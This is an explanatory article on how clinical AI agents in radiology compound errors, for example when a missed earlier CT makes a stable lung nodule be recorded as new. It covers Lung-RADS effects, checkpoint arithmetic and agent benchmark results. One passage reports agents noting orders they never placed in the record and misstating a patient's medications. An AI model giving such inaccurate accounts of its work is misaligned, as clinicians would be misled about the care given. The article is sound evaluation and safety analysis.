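# Cascading errors in clinical AI agents: how a missed earlier scan becomes a false finding in a patient's record

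## How an AI agent handles a scan, from search to record

A clinical AI agent is a language model that carries out a medical task as a series of actions with hospital software, using the result of each action to choose the next. In radiology, such an agent can look up a patient's earlier scans, run measuring software on them, draft a report and pass the draft on towards the patient's record. Each step uses the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can carry through to the record. If the search misses a scan from three years ago, the record can describe a stable lung nodule as new, even when the comparison, measurements and wording all work as designed.

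Radiologists could make this mistake long before AI, whenever an old film was missing or at another hospital. But a radiologist who runs the search personally knows how thorough it was. With an agent, the person who checks the result may see only a finished draft, after the agent has already used the search results in several later steps.

### Reading a follow-up scan

Doctors order follow-up scans to find out whether something has changed, such as whether a known spot on a patient's liver has grown. The radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, cannot tell from the new images alone.

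The radiologist, or the viewing software, first searches the hospital's image archive for priors, which are earlier examinations of the same patient. There may be none or dozens, and many won't be useful (an ankle X-ray doesn't show the liver). From the useful ones, the radiologist picks a baseline, the examination used to judge change. This choice can affect whether a lesion, an area of tissue that looks abnormal, appears to be growing. Suppose a lesion measured 10 mm two years ago, 11 mm last year and 12 mm today. The difference from last year's scan is 1 mm, and two careful people measuring the same lesion can easily disagree by that much. The 2 mm difference from the older scan starts to look like slow growth.

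Next, the radiologist matches each lesion on the new scan with its counterpart on the old one. A liver or lung can contain several lesions, and the patient will have lain and breathed a little differently for each scan. The radiologist then measures each lesion on both scans and judges the interval change, which is whether the lesion has grown, shrunk, stayed the same or appeared since the earlier scan. A radiologist can show growth by pointing to the lesion on both images, but calling a lesion new depends on its absence from an adequate earlier scan of the same spot.

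The draft report usually describes what is visible, gives a short conclusion called the impression, and often recommends a next step, such as another scan in six months. It also normally names the prior scan or notes that none was available. That line may be the only trace of the search that a later reader sees. The radiologist then signs the draft, which makes it part of the official record.

Several computer systems share this work. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025), a review of how agents could fit into the specialty, describes three of them. The image archive (PACS) stores and distributes the images. A radiology information system handles scheduling and reporting, and a hospital information system handles patient administration and clinical history. The signed report also goes into the health record, the electronic file of notes, results, diagnoses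 and orders that later care relies on.

The image archive, the report and the health record also have different readers. Radiologists and image-analysis software are the main users of the archive. The report goes to the doctor who ordered the scan, who may act on the impression without opening the images. The health record reaches everyone who treats the patient afterwards, including people who have no particular reason to doubt a line that a colleague signed years ago. Patients read the reports too, and they now view nearly half of them before the ordering doctor does, according to *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Imaging Technology News. The radiologist who reads the patient's next scan will use the old report as a guide to the old images, so an error in the report can affect the new reading.

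### Classifiers, pipelines and agents

Most AI tools in radiology do one job. An image classifier gives an image a label, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", and a detector also marks where the finding is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a recent example from the company DeepHealth in September 2026. The software detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A radiologist who doubts a mark can look at the same spot and decide. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) count more than 530 radiology algorithms that the FDA had cleared by 2025, about 76% of all the AI devices on its list. They note that such tools are narrow; for example, a program that finds blood clots in the lung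 cannot write the report, and one that checks for left-right mix-ups cannot fetch an earlier scan.

A fixed pipeline joins several such tools in an order a programmer set in advance. It might always fetch the patient's most recent earlier chest CT, run a nodule detector on both that scan and the new one, and put the results into a template. The pipeline is still fixed if a language model does some of the steps, such as the writing, because the sequence is the same for every patient.

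In an AI agent, the language model chooses the steps during the task. *Agentic systems in radiology* (Tzanis, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The model first interprets the request and forms a plan ("think"). It then calls a tool, such as a database query or measuring software ("act"), and reads the result ("observe"). If the task is unfinished, the model revises the plan and repeats the loop. According to Bluethgen and colleagues, the loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, hits a critical error, or uses up its budget of time or computation.

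A pipeline and an agent behave differently when a step goes badly. If a query for earlier chest scans returns nothing, a pipeline does whatever its programmer specified, such as halting or printing "no prior available". An agent may widen the dates, try another name for the examination or query a different system, and this ability to keep searching is a large part of its appeal. But it may also accept the empty result and continue. Its response can vary from patient to patient, so anyone who wants to know why a report has no comparison with an earlier scan has to reconstruct the agent's choices from a log.

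Bluethgen and colleagues sketch how an agent would handle a chest X-ray inside existing hospital systems. A radiologist opens a study, which notifies the agent. The agent retrieves earlier X-rays from the archive and passes old and new images to a model trained to read them. It then fetches a report template from a database, fills it with the model's findings and sends the draft to the radiology information system, where the radiologist reviews it. The radiologist has no set role between opening the study and receiving the draft, so nobody looks at which earlier X-rays the agent retrieved until the text that depends on them is complete.

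The boundary between pipeline and agent is blurry, and Bluethgen and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They advise against giving a system more autonomy than its task needs. Where the steps are known and control matters, which they think is true of many radiology tasks, a fixed workflow is easier to audit and maintain. The label "agentic AI" is also unreliable. Yi and colleagues cite a 2026 systematic review of agents in brain and spine imaging that screened 230 records and found nine that met its criteria. About 30% of the screened papers had presented conventional deep learning as agentic AI.

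### Where agents stand at the end of 2026

Research reviews and vendor announcements give rather different pictures of how far AI agents have entered radiology practice. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that agentic AI had not entered it. (Van Veen, the second author, works for HOPPR, which has since begun to sell an agent.) In September 2026 Yi and colleagues still found prototypes that work in controlled settings but no prospective clinical deployments, meaning trials that follow real patients forward from the start. One of those prototypes, from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, uses nine agents to handle trauma scans, from choosing the scan protocol to alerting the clinician, but it is only a proof of concept.

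The wider medical literature looks similar. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps 557 studies, most of which used public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data or small expert panels. The agents that hospitals and clinics already use tend to do administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing, according to *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026).

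Vendors are selling software for the drafting step, and they call some of it an agent. HOPPR's Presto Agent went on sale in June 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), it takes findings from the AI models a radiology practice has selected, pulls measurements from ultrasound worksheets and scanned documents, and places the results in each radiologist's own template. From that description, it sounds more like a pipeline than an agent in the sense above, but errors in the upstream models' findings still carry over into the draft.

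Jacobian, another vendor, has a reporting platform that works more like a loop. An agent adapts a machine-written draft to the habits of the radiologist and the department. When the radiologist adds a finding, the agent sends it back to the image-reading model, ARIES, which re-evaluates the examination and updates the draft. ARIES comes from a research-focused collaboration (Imaging Technology News, *Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform*, 2026), so the platform's existence doesn't show that hospitals use the whole loop on patients.

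Most software that reads the images and drafts the full report is still awaiting permission in the United States. Aidoc's First Read was investigational on 30 November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). A system from Harrison.ai is also investigational. It comes closest to the chain described above because it works from the current image together with relevant earlier scans, the patient's history and earlier reports. The company's statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says that a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. Breakthrough designation gives a promising device closer contact with the regulator during review, but it is not a clearance. By the company's figure, only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation.

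Machine drafts have nonetheless reached real patients. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that one institution used a model to draft reports for all plain X-rays in its live workflow from November 2023 to April 2024. Rad AI projects that its AI reporting tools will reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). This forecast is the vendor's own and counts reporting tools in general rather than agents.

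Commercial products are furthest along in drafting, and single-task tools for detection and measurement have existed for years. As far as the published evidence shows, only research systems and proposals describe an agent that searches the archive by itself, chooses a baseline, judges the change and prepares an entry for the record. Vendors are, however, connecting the existing parts.

### Cascading errors, grounding and checkpoints

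A cascading error is an error in one step that later steps build on as if it were correct. For example, a search misses an earlier scan, so the comparison step finds no earlier lesion and the draft report calls the lesion new. Xu and colleagues write that an older, standalone model may produce a single flawed output, whereas an agent's errors can compound across dependent actions before a person intervenes.

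Information can also be lost gradually as agents reword a finding. Bluethgen and colleagues imagine a radiologist who reports a 12 mm "part-solid ground-glass nodule", a hazy spot with a denser portion. For this finding, they give a repeat CT in three to six months. One agent shortens the description to "ground-glass nodule", and the interval becomes six to twelve months. A second agent writes "pulmonary opacity", which carries no clear recommendation. The size stays at 12 mm, so a check of the size alone would miss these changes.

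A false finding is an untrue statement in the record about the patient's body or how it has changed over time. If a report describes a liver lesion as new when it was already visible on a scan five years ago, that is a false finding, even if the lesion is real and the software measured it perfectly. A second radiologist might spot an ordinary misreading by looking at the same image, but would have difficulty catching this error because nothing on today's scan shows that an older one exists.

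Grounding means tying a statement to the right patient, examination, date and place in the image. The phrase "8 mm, left lower lobe" is grounded if a reader can trace it to a specific spot on one of that patient's scans. Bluethgen and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any connection between an agent's internal processing and signals from the real world, but a statement about change must be grounded in the stricter sense in both scans.

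A checkpoint is a point where a person or program can stop, question or correct the chain. For example, a program could block the word "new" until a radiologist has confirmed that no earlier scan exists. The most familiar checkpoint is sign-off, which comes late, just before the action boundary (the moment between an agent's proposal to change the record and the change itself).

Designers can place checkpoints earlier. In a second design from Bluethgen and colleagues, for lung cancer screening, the radiologist reviews the nodules that the software has detected before the agent assigns a risk category and drafts the report. If the radiologist catches a false detection at this step, it goes no further. But by then the agent has already collected the patient's earlier CTs and software has aligned them with the new one, so a radiologist who reviews only the detected nodules would not notice that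 an earlier scan is missing.

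## A stable lung nodule reported as new: a worked example

This case is invented. In October 2026, a 66-year-old former smoker has a chest CT in a lung cancer screening programme. The scan shows a 7 mm solid nodule, a small round patch of dense tissue, in the upper lobe of the right lung. The patient also had a chest CT for a cough in October 2024, at another hospital in the same group, and it shows the same nodule at the same size. The image archive holds both scans, but the agent's search misses the older one because the other hospital filed it under a different patient number.

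Five more steps follow the search. One assigns a category from Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology (ACR) scale for lung cancer screening. A higher category means a stronger suspicion of cancer and usually an earlier next scan.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Patient number; chest CTs from the past five years | 0 earlier scans |
| Comparison | One nodule on the 2026 scan; an empty list of earlier nodules | No earlier counterpart, so status "new" |
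| Measurement | The nodule on the 2026 scan | 7.4 mm by 6.6 mm, mean 7.0 mm |
| Classification | Solid, 7.0 mm, new | Lung-RADS 4A |
| Drafting | The results above | "New 7 mm solid nodule, right upper lobe. Lung-RADS 4A. CT in 3 months." |
| Writing to the record | The draft, once a radiologist has signed it | "New lung nodule, October 2026", and an order for a CT in January 2027 |

Someone who tested these steps one at a time would find little wrong. The archive has no earlier chest CT under that patient number. The measuring software gets the size right, and it averages the long and short axes to one decimal place, as ACR's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022) requires. A new solid nodule of 6 mm to just under 8 mm belongs in category 4A. The results, the draft and the record all agree. The radiologist who signs can confirm from the 2026 scan that the nodule is there and that its size is correct.

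The comparison step is the most doubtful. If the agent has no earlier scan to compare, it can correctly report that it found no earlier counterpart, but "new" implies that the nodule was absent before. The available labels can cause this error. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a proposed design for reporting software, lists five statuses for a lesion: new, stable, increased, decreased and resolved. None of them fits a nodule that has nothing to compare it with, and "new" is the closest. The design also calls for a visible warning when the comparison is limited. A hospital would probably notice the flaw quickly, because the same rule would label every nodule on a patient's first scan as new. The obvious fix is to add a sixth label, "no comparison available".

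That repair doesn't help if the search returns only some of the earlier scans. Suppose the patient also had a chest CT in 2022, before the nodule appeared, and the search returns that scan but not the one from 2024. The comparison step then has a good image of the right lung with no nodule. A careful radiologist with the same two scans would also call the nodule new. "New since 2022" would be true, but the category would still be wrong because it wouldn't reflect the two years in which the nodule did not grow.

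### What the word "new" changes

The same 7 mm nodule can fall into four Lung-RADS categories, depending on what the radiologist knows about its past.

| What the radiologist knows | Category | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The nodule was the same size two years ago | 2, benign | CT in 12 months |
| No earlier scan is available for comparison | 3, probably benign | CT in 6 months |
| The nodule is new since an earlier scan | 4A, suspicious | CT in 3 months |
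| An earlier CT exists and staff are locating it | 0, incomplete | Compare with the earlier CT, then assign a category |

The top row goes slightly beyond the wording of the table. ACR moves a category 3 nodule to category 2 if it has not grown by a follow-up scan at six months. The invented nodule has not grown in two years, so category 2 seems the natural reading. ACR counts categories 1 and 2 as a negative screen and categories 3 and 4 as positive. The missed scan therefore turns a negative screen into a positive one, even if the report treats the nodule as a first finding rather than calling it "new".

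Correcting a false 4A takes two more CTs and nine months, even if the nodule remains stable. The patient has another CT in January 2027. If the nodule is unchanged, it drops to category 3, and the patient needs a further CT in July. If it is still unchanged then, it drops to category 2. Had the older scan been used for comparison, the nodule would have been category 2 in October 2026, and the next CT would not have been due until October 2027.

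For solid nodules from 4 mm to just under 15 mm, "new" always raises the category by one step. This makes sense because a nodule that was absent from the last scan has grown to its present size since then. Imaging Technology News (2021) reported that Mark Hammer and Suzanne Byrne, who tested Lung-RADS on 185 patients with earlier CTs, concluded that "new nodules warrant smaller size thresholds than existing nodules". The consequences of a false "new" are more serious for larger nodules. If the nodule in this invented example measured 8 mm, the error would put it in category 4B, where the options include a PET/CT scan and taking a tissue sample.

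A missed scan can also make a nodule look safer than it is. If a CT from a year ago had shown the nodule at 5 mm, the 2 mm of growth would exceed ACR's threshold of 1.5 mm in 12 months and put the nodule in category 4A. Without that CT, a radiologist who treats the nodule as a first finding would put it in category 3 and wait six months instead of three.

In Australia's national screening programme, missing an earlier scan can change the method used to assess a nodule as well as the nodule's category. Radiologists there assess a first scan with the PanCan model, which estimates the risk of cancer from facts such as age, family history and the nodule's size and position (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026, *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*). The model does not account for growth, so McCusker, Ellis and colleagues say that radiologists should not use it when an earlier CT is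 available. Follow-up scans are assessed under separate rules based on Lung-RADS. If an agent missed the only earlier CT, the patient would be assessed with PanCan instead of those rules.

### The two meanings of an empty search

Radiologists can already assign category 0 to a scan while staff locate an earlier chest CT. ACR describes the category as temporary. Once the older scan arrives, the radiologist compares the two and assigns a new category. About 1% of screening scans fall into category 0, but that figure also includes scans that don't show all of the lungs and scans with signs of infection. In the invented case, category 0 would have stopped the chain of errors before the word "new" reached the draft.

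However, a radiologist will only use it if they know or suspect that an older scan exists, and they often have to learn this from the patient. Hayward, Ray and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Screening Mammography Outcomes Through Comparison With Multiple Prior Mammograms*, describe the routine at a breast screening centre in San Francisco. Staff encourage women to obtain their earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) from other centres, or ask them to sign a form so that the centre can request them. The radiologist reports the new mammogram the next day, whether or not the earlier ones have arrived. If they arrive later, the radiologist adds to the report and revises the assessment. An agent that only queries the archive has no way to ask the patient about earlier scans.

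An empty search result can mean that no prior scan exists or that the search missed one. The 7 mm nodule belongs in category 3 if there is no prior, but if there is one, it belongs in category 0 until someone finds the scan. The next step in the chain receives an empty list either way. The agent could also pass on details such as which archives, patient numbers and dates it searched. But if the draft says only "no prior available", a reader can't tell whether the agent searched one archive or five.

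An empty search result is more likely to be wrong when more of the patients have had an earlier scan. Suppose a search misses 2% of earlier scans, and 90% of 10,000 patients have one. The search comes back empty for the 1,000 patients with no earlier scan and for 180 whose scan it missed, so about 15% of the empty results are wrong. In a follow-up clinic where 99% of 10,000 patients have an earlier scan, the same search comes back empty for 100 patients who have none and 198 whose scan it missed, so about two thirds of the empty results are wrong. In such a clinic, an agent should treat "0 earlier scans" as a probable fault.

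### What happens when radiologists read without priors

Most of the evidence on human readers comes from mammography, where researchers can count recalls, the cases in which a woman has to come back for more tests. *Differential value of comparison with previous examinations in diagnostic versus screening mammography* (Burnside, Sickles and colleagues, 2002) is the closest match to the invented case. It covered 38,456 screening examinations of women who had all had mammograms before. The recall rate was 3.8% when the radiologist compared the new images with older ones and 4.9% when they did not, a difference of about 110 recalls per 10,000 examinations. The number of cancers found did not differ significantly. The women were not randomly assigned, so part of the gap in recalls may have other causes.

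Hayward and colleagues found a much larger difference in 46,288 screening mammograms. The recall rate was 16.6% with no prior, 7.8% with one prior and 6.3% with two or more. But they warn that the group with no priors consisted mostly of women at their first screening, so it mainly shows what happens when no prior exists. Burnside and colleagues measured what happens when one exists and nobody uses it. Using the 16.6% to estimate the effect of a failed search would therefore probably overstate it. The difference between one prior and several is more useful here. After adjustment for age, the odds of recall were 14% lower with two or more priors than with one, and the radiologists also found more cancers (6.6 per 1,000 examinations, against 4.3). So an agent that returns only one of several earlier scans may still do some harm.

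Reader experiments avoid the problem of comparing different patients, because the same people read the same images twice. Diagnostic Imaging's *How Does Access to Previous Mammography Exams Impact Current Mammography Interpretation* describes one in which eight readers assessed 72 screening mammograms with priors and then, six months later, without them. The readers correctly cleared 91.1% of the cancer-free cases with priors and 76.3% without them, so false alarms rose from about 9 to about 24 per 100 cancer-free cases. The share of cancers they caught did not change significantly. Judith Akwo, who led the experiment, found much the same with 13 radiographers, the staff who take the images, according to the doctoral thesis *Impact of prior mammograms on observer performance in screening mammography* (2025).

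These experiments are small, but results in the wider literature are mostly similar. Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023) reviewed 15 studies in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* and concluded that prior mammograms reduce recalls and false alarms without affecting how many cancers radiologists find. Most of the 15 studies did not adjust for other differences that might explain the result.

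The best available figure for lung scans is an estimate from a German trial that offered yearly CT scans to 2,029 people with a history of heavy smoking. In the first round, 20% of them needed an early repeat scan because of a suspicious finding. In rounds two to four, when radiologists had the earlier scans, the figure fell to 3–4%. The researchers estimated that without the earlier scans it would have been around 30% in those later rounds, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported. The trial didn't test this by withholding scans, but the gap is so wide that the effect would still be large even if the estimate were well off. Nikolaus Becker, who headed the study, concluded that a screening programme has to keep all earlier images and results available, according to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) statement *Early recall rates decline after second round of lung cancer screening*.

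Radiologists may not always ask for an older scan when they need it. Antonius Roelofs and colleagues studied this with 12 experienced radiologists and 160 mammograms. When the radiologists had to request prior mammograms, they did so in only 24% to 33% of cases, as HealthDay's *Access to prior mammograms reduces unnecessary referrals* reported. Viewing the priors could cut unnecessary recalls by up to 44%, according to Imaging Technology News' *Prior mammogram viewing increases radiologist accuracy*.

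The readers in these experiments knew they had no earlier image and could allow for that. The radiologist in the invented case starts from a draft that already describes the nodule as new. I expect this to make matters worse, but none of these studies tested it.

### How the errors add up

The usual estimate of a chain's reliability assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ. For six steps that each work 98% of the time, this gives 0.98⁶, or about 89%, so roughly one chain in nine would contain an error.

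The steps in the invented case are not independent. If the search works 98% of the time and no other step makes a mistake of its own, the chain succeeds 98% of the time. In the other 2%, the failed search also spoils the comparison, the category, the draft and the record entry. Multiplying the steps' success rates as if they were independent gives 89%, which underestimates the chain's reliability. Assuming that checkpoints are independent is dangerous because it overestimates reliability.

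To see why, take 10,000 follow-up scans of patients who all have a useful prior. The expected number of false findings is:

scans × miss rate × share of affected lesions × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × (1 − *c*₃)

Here each *c* is the share of these errors that one checkpoint catches. The rates assumed in this example are made up for illustration. We assume that the search misses the prior scan in 2% of cases, which is 200 scans, and that 10% of those scans show a stable nodule that the chain will report as new. That leaves 20 false findings before any checks. The 10% is at least plausible, since ACR estimates that 9% of screening scans fall into category 3, which includes a 7 mm solid nodule on a first scan. We then add three checkpoints: a program that looks for contradictions in the draft, a second AI model that reviews it, and the radiologist. We assume that in general tests they catch 50%,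 50% and 80% of errors, respectively.

| Checkpoints | Calculation | False findings per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 | 20 |
| All three, if they catch errors independently | 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 1 |
| All three, if they see only the new scan, the empty search result and the draft | 20 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 20 |
| The radiologist alone, with a fresh search in 30% of cases | 20 × 0.7 | 14 |
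| One program that looks for old reports in a different system and catches 80% | 20 × 0.2 | 4 |

The three checkpoints are calculated to cut the errors from 20 to 1, but in practice they may not catch any. The draft has no contradiction that the program could detect, the second model receives the same empty list, and the radiologist sees a nodule that matches the draft's description. The 80% catch rate is an average over many kinds of error, and the rate for a particular kind can be close to zero if the checker's inputs contain no evidence of the error. Adding more reviewers with the same inputs would not help either.

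The 30% in the table comes from the upper part of the range Roelofs and colleagues found, and the calculation generously assumes that every fresh search succeeds. Radiologists might ask more often when a draft says "new" and "suspicious", so the true figure could be better than 14. Even so, in this example one mediocre check with its own source of information does better than three checks that use the same source as the agent.

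### How this differs from one misread image

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) shows what ordinary image errors look like. It compared the output of an FDA-cleared nodule detector with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CTs at Massachusetts General Hospital. The two differed in 84% of the scans. In 52%, the difference involved a nodule that could affect the patient's care: the software had missed a nodule, marked a false one, got its size or density wrong, or put it in the wrong lobe of the lung. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed the disputed scans and sided with the original report in all but two. The reviewer could see that report, which may have favoured it. Still, the software made many mistakes, and few of them seem to have reached the reports, because the radiologists could check each one against the image.

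In the invented case, the error is in the search, so checking the 2026 scan would not reveal it. A second opinion on that scan would confirm that the nodule is solid, 7 mm across and in the right upper lobe, which would make the report look more trustworthy.

The later steps have the same effect. If the agent reported only that the nodule was new, someone might ask for the evidence. By the time the claim reaches the record, it comes with a measurement to a tenth of a millimetre, a category from a national standard, a matching follow-up date and a radiologist's signature. The measurement is accurate, and the category and date are right for a new nodule, but none of these details is evidence that the nodule is new.

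The error can also outlast the follow-up it causes. When the patient returns in January 2027, the agent's search finds the October 2026 scan. Because the search returns a result, nothing prompts a wider one, and the new report describes the nodule as stable since October 2026. By July the nodule is back in category 2 and the patient's care looks normal again, but the record still dates the nodule two years too late. McCusker and colleagues explain that in the Australian programme a category 2 nodule must stay stable for at least 24 months before the patient can return to a scan every two years. If those months are counted from 2026 instead of 2024, the patient may have yearly scans for longer than necessary.

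Tests on single images cannot measure this kind of failure. They check whether the software finds, measures and locates the nodules in one scan, and it would do all three correctly on the 2026 scan. Kazemzadeh and Naderi argue that one overall accuracy score is not enough for reporting software, and they list matching earlier examinations among the things developers should test separately. For an agent, a useful test would start with patients whose earlier scans are already known from another source. The testers could then count how often the agent finds those scans, and check every nodule it reports as new against all of them.

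## Agents that search patient records: where the right examination gets lost

Most published tests of agents that search patient data use health records rather than image archives, so the agent usually has to find blood results, prescriptions or notes. These tests are still relevant to scans because an agent looks for a chest CT in much the same way as a potassium level, by sending a query with several conditions and receiving whatever meets all of them.

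### How a query misses an existing examination

Many health record systems accept queries in a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real hospital patients, with names removed and dates shifted. One question asked when a patient's breathing rate had first been below 23 breaths a minute that day. The agent searched for that patient's observations from that day under the international code for breathing rate (9279-1). The patient had a reading of 21 at two in the morning, but the hospital had filed it under a local code, 220210, so the server returned nothing. The agent concluded, "No such observation was found today."

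The server processed the query correctly and returned an empty list, not an error message. The search leaves out any item that fails one condition, even if it meets all the others, so each added condition can exclude the right examination.

Image archives use a different standard, DICOM, but a search there has similar conditions, such as the patient number, the date and the type of scan. In the invented case, the older CT was missing because another hospital had filed it under a different patient number. Several other faults could have hidden the same scan:

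| Fault in the search | What happens to the October 2024 CT | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Date filter too narrow | A search of the past 18 months doesn't reach it | A wider range of dates |
| Wrong name or code | A search for "CT chest" skips a scan filed as "CT thorax" | A broader search by body part |
| No sort instruction | The archive lists a CT from 2022 first, and the agent uses that one | Sorting by date, newest first |
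| Second patient number | It is filed under a number that the agent didn't query | An index that links the patient's numbers |
| Another hospital's archive | The agent queried only its own hospital's archive | A query to the other archive |

An agent that tries again after an empty result can recover from a narrow date filter or a wrong code. Retrying doesn't help if the scan is filed under a second patient number, because every new query uses the same wrong number. If the query lacks a sort instruction, the search can return the wrong scan, and the agent has no reason to try again because the result isn't empty.

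Agents also look in the wrong part of the record. For one question in FHIR-AgentBench, the agent had to count how many times staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening). It fetched 98 entries filed as procedures, found no match and answered 0. The hospital stores these measurements as observations, and the correct answer was 68.

The design of the search tool made a large difference. With OpenAI's o4-mini, agents that wrote their own queries retrieved 43% of the items they needed. This rose to 58% when Lee and colleagues gave them a simpler tool that fetched every item of one type for the patient, and to 71% when the agents could also look at the results and search again. But broad searches return many irrelevant items (the average patient had about 9,000 items in total), and even with the best design, agents answered only half the questions correctly.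 Agents also can't treat every empty list as a fault, because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions was empty.

### Tasks that read the record and tasks that change it

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a health record using data from 100 Stanford patients, with about 785,000 entries. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for it. In each of up to eight rounds, the agent can read from the record with a GET request, add to it with a POST request, or finish. Half of the tasks only require reading, such as finding the latest magnesium level. The other half change the record, for example by ordering potassium if the patient's level is low.

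Nine of the 12 models did better on the reading tasks than on the tasks that changed the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best overall, completed 85% of the reading tasks and 54% of the tasks that changed the record. The other three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better on the tasks that changed the record. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 71% of those and 53% of the reading tasks.

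A task that changes the record often begins with a search, which adds steps that can go wrong, so the gap doesn't show that changing the record is harder in itself. Claude completed every one-step task but only 23% of those with three or more steps. Some failures were about format, such as a full sentence where the grader expected a bare number. No POST request reached the record. The software checked the request's basic format and returned a success message to the agent, and a grader checked the contents afterwards. The test therefore couldn't show whether an agent would notice an order that failed to go through.

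Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, examined the wrong answers on MedAgentBench and found three main kinds of error:

- **Retrieval.** Some agents reported "no recent potassium level found" when the record contained one, probably because of a faulty date filter or an incomplete query. Others returned the wrong value because they had not asked the server to sort the results.
- **Aggregation.** Agents miscalculated figures such as the average glucose over 24 hours, sometimes after retrieving the right readings.
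- **Thresholds.** In nine cases, an agent judged a borderline value "not low" when the correct response was to order a replacement.

They then wrote 200 new tasks of each kind and tried them on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored 42.5% and 54.5% on retrieval at baseline, and both scored 100% when explicitly told to sort by date. This simple fix suggests that many of the failures came from an underspecified query rather than from difficulty understanding the request. However, the retrieval tasks covered only 11 laboratory tests in one hospital's data. Each task also supplied the patient's number, and sorting by date wouldn't find a scan that the hospital had filed under a different one.

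Even with perfect retrieval, the models often failed at the later steps. GPT-4o-mini got 28% of the aggregation tasks right and Claude got 64%. On the threshold tasks, they scored 32% and 38%. Judging a nodule takes similar skills, because the agent has to include every relevant scan and then apply a cut-off such as 1.5 mm of growth.

Newer models do far better on the original tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 91% of them, or 98% with an added memory component, in a follow-up paper cited by *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. Longer tasks were still hard for the models of spring 2026. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, with an average of 27 tool calls each. This time the agents' orders went into the simulated record, where the graders looked for them. GPT-5.5,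 the best of 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% of them on all three attempts.

The graders also checked 670 intermediate points. Averaged across the models, about 12% of the failures were in retrieving data, 50% in clinical reasoning, 19% in carrying out actions and 18% in documentation. These shares depend on how many points of each kind the graders checked, so the 12% isn't the rate at which searches fail.

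In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, when either model failed on retrieval, it had usually never fetched the item. Most documentation failures came from mistakes in earlier steps, which is the cascading pattern. In most of the failed actions, the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never created it in the record, so a doctor who read the note would think someone had ordered the test. Claude also wrote that a patient was not taking a certain type of stomach medicine when the record listed one. GPT-5.5 made such errors less often and searched more, with about 42 tool calls per task to Claude's 25.

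### Right patient, wrong episode

Most of these tests grade the answer, which can be correct even when the search was flawed. Mantravadi and colleagues give the example of a wrong date filter that happens to return the right value. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also grades the agent's intermediate work. In its 126 tasks, an agent analyses a patient's history from structured records, notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds. The agent has to work out which hospital admission, intensive care stay or study each item belongs to. Some studies carry no admission number, so the agent must place them using other information, such as their dates. It submits its intermediate tables with its answer, and a program compares both with a reference solution.

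To find out where the work went wrong, Zhu and colleagues ran the submissions through a fixed sequence of gates. They used 101 of the tasks and ten agents (two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, each in five agent designs), which gives 1,010 "records", each being one agent's attempt at one task, not a patient's file.

| Gate | What the program checks | Attempts that passed this gate and all earlier ones | Attempts that first failed here |
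|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The submission is complete and readable | 932 (92.3%) | 78 |
| Patient | The data belong to the right patient | 899 (89.0%) | 33 |
| Episode | The data belong to the right admission, stay or study | 59 (5.8%) | 840 |
| Time | The data fall within the right period | 57 (5.6%) | 2 |
| Analysis | The group of cases, the evidence and the method are right | 0 | 57 |
| Final answer | The answer matches the reference | 0 | 0 |

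Agents nearly always identified the right patient but nearly always got the episode wrong. In the failures that Zhu and colleagues inspected, agents compared heart ultrasounds that were not consecutive or assigned one chest X-ray to several admissions. On one type of task, 33 of 60 submissions contained duplicate episodes. These mistakes happen before any calculation, so they change what the agent measures.

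The program logs only the first check that each attempt fails. At least 840 attempts failed the episode check, and only 59 reached the time gate, so the table doesn't show that dates were easy. We also can't tell whether the 840 would have succeeded with the right episodes, because all 57 attempts that reached the analysis gate failed there, and many of the 840 might have too. Had the program checked the analysis first, analysis might have looked like the main problem. Counting every failed check would instead overstate the later problems, because one wrong set of episodes can cause several later checks to fail.

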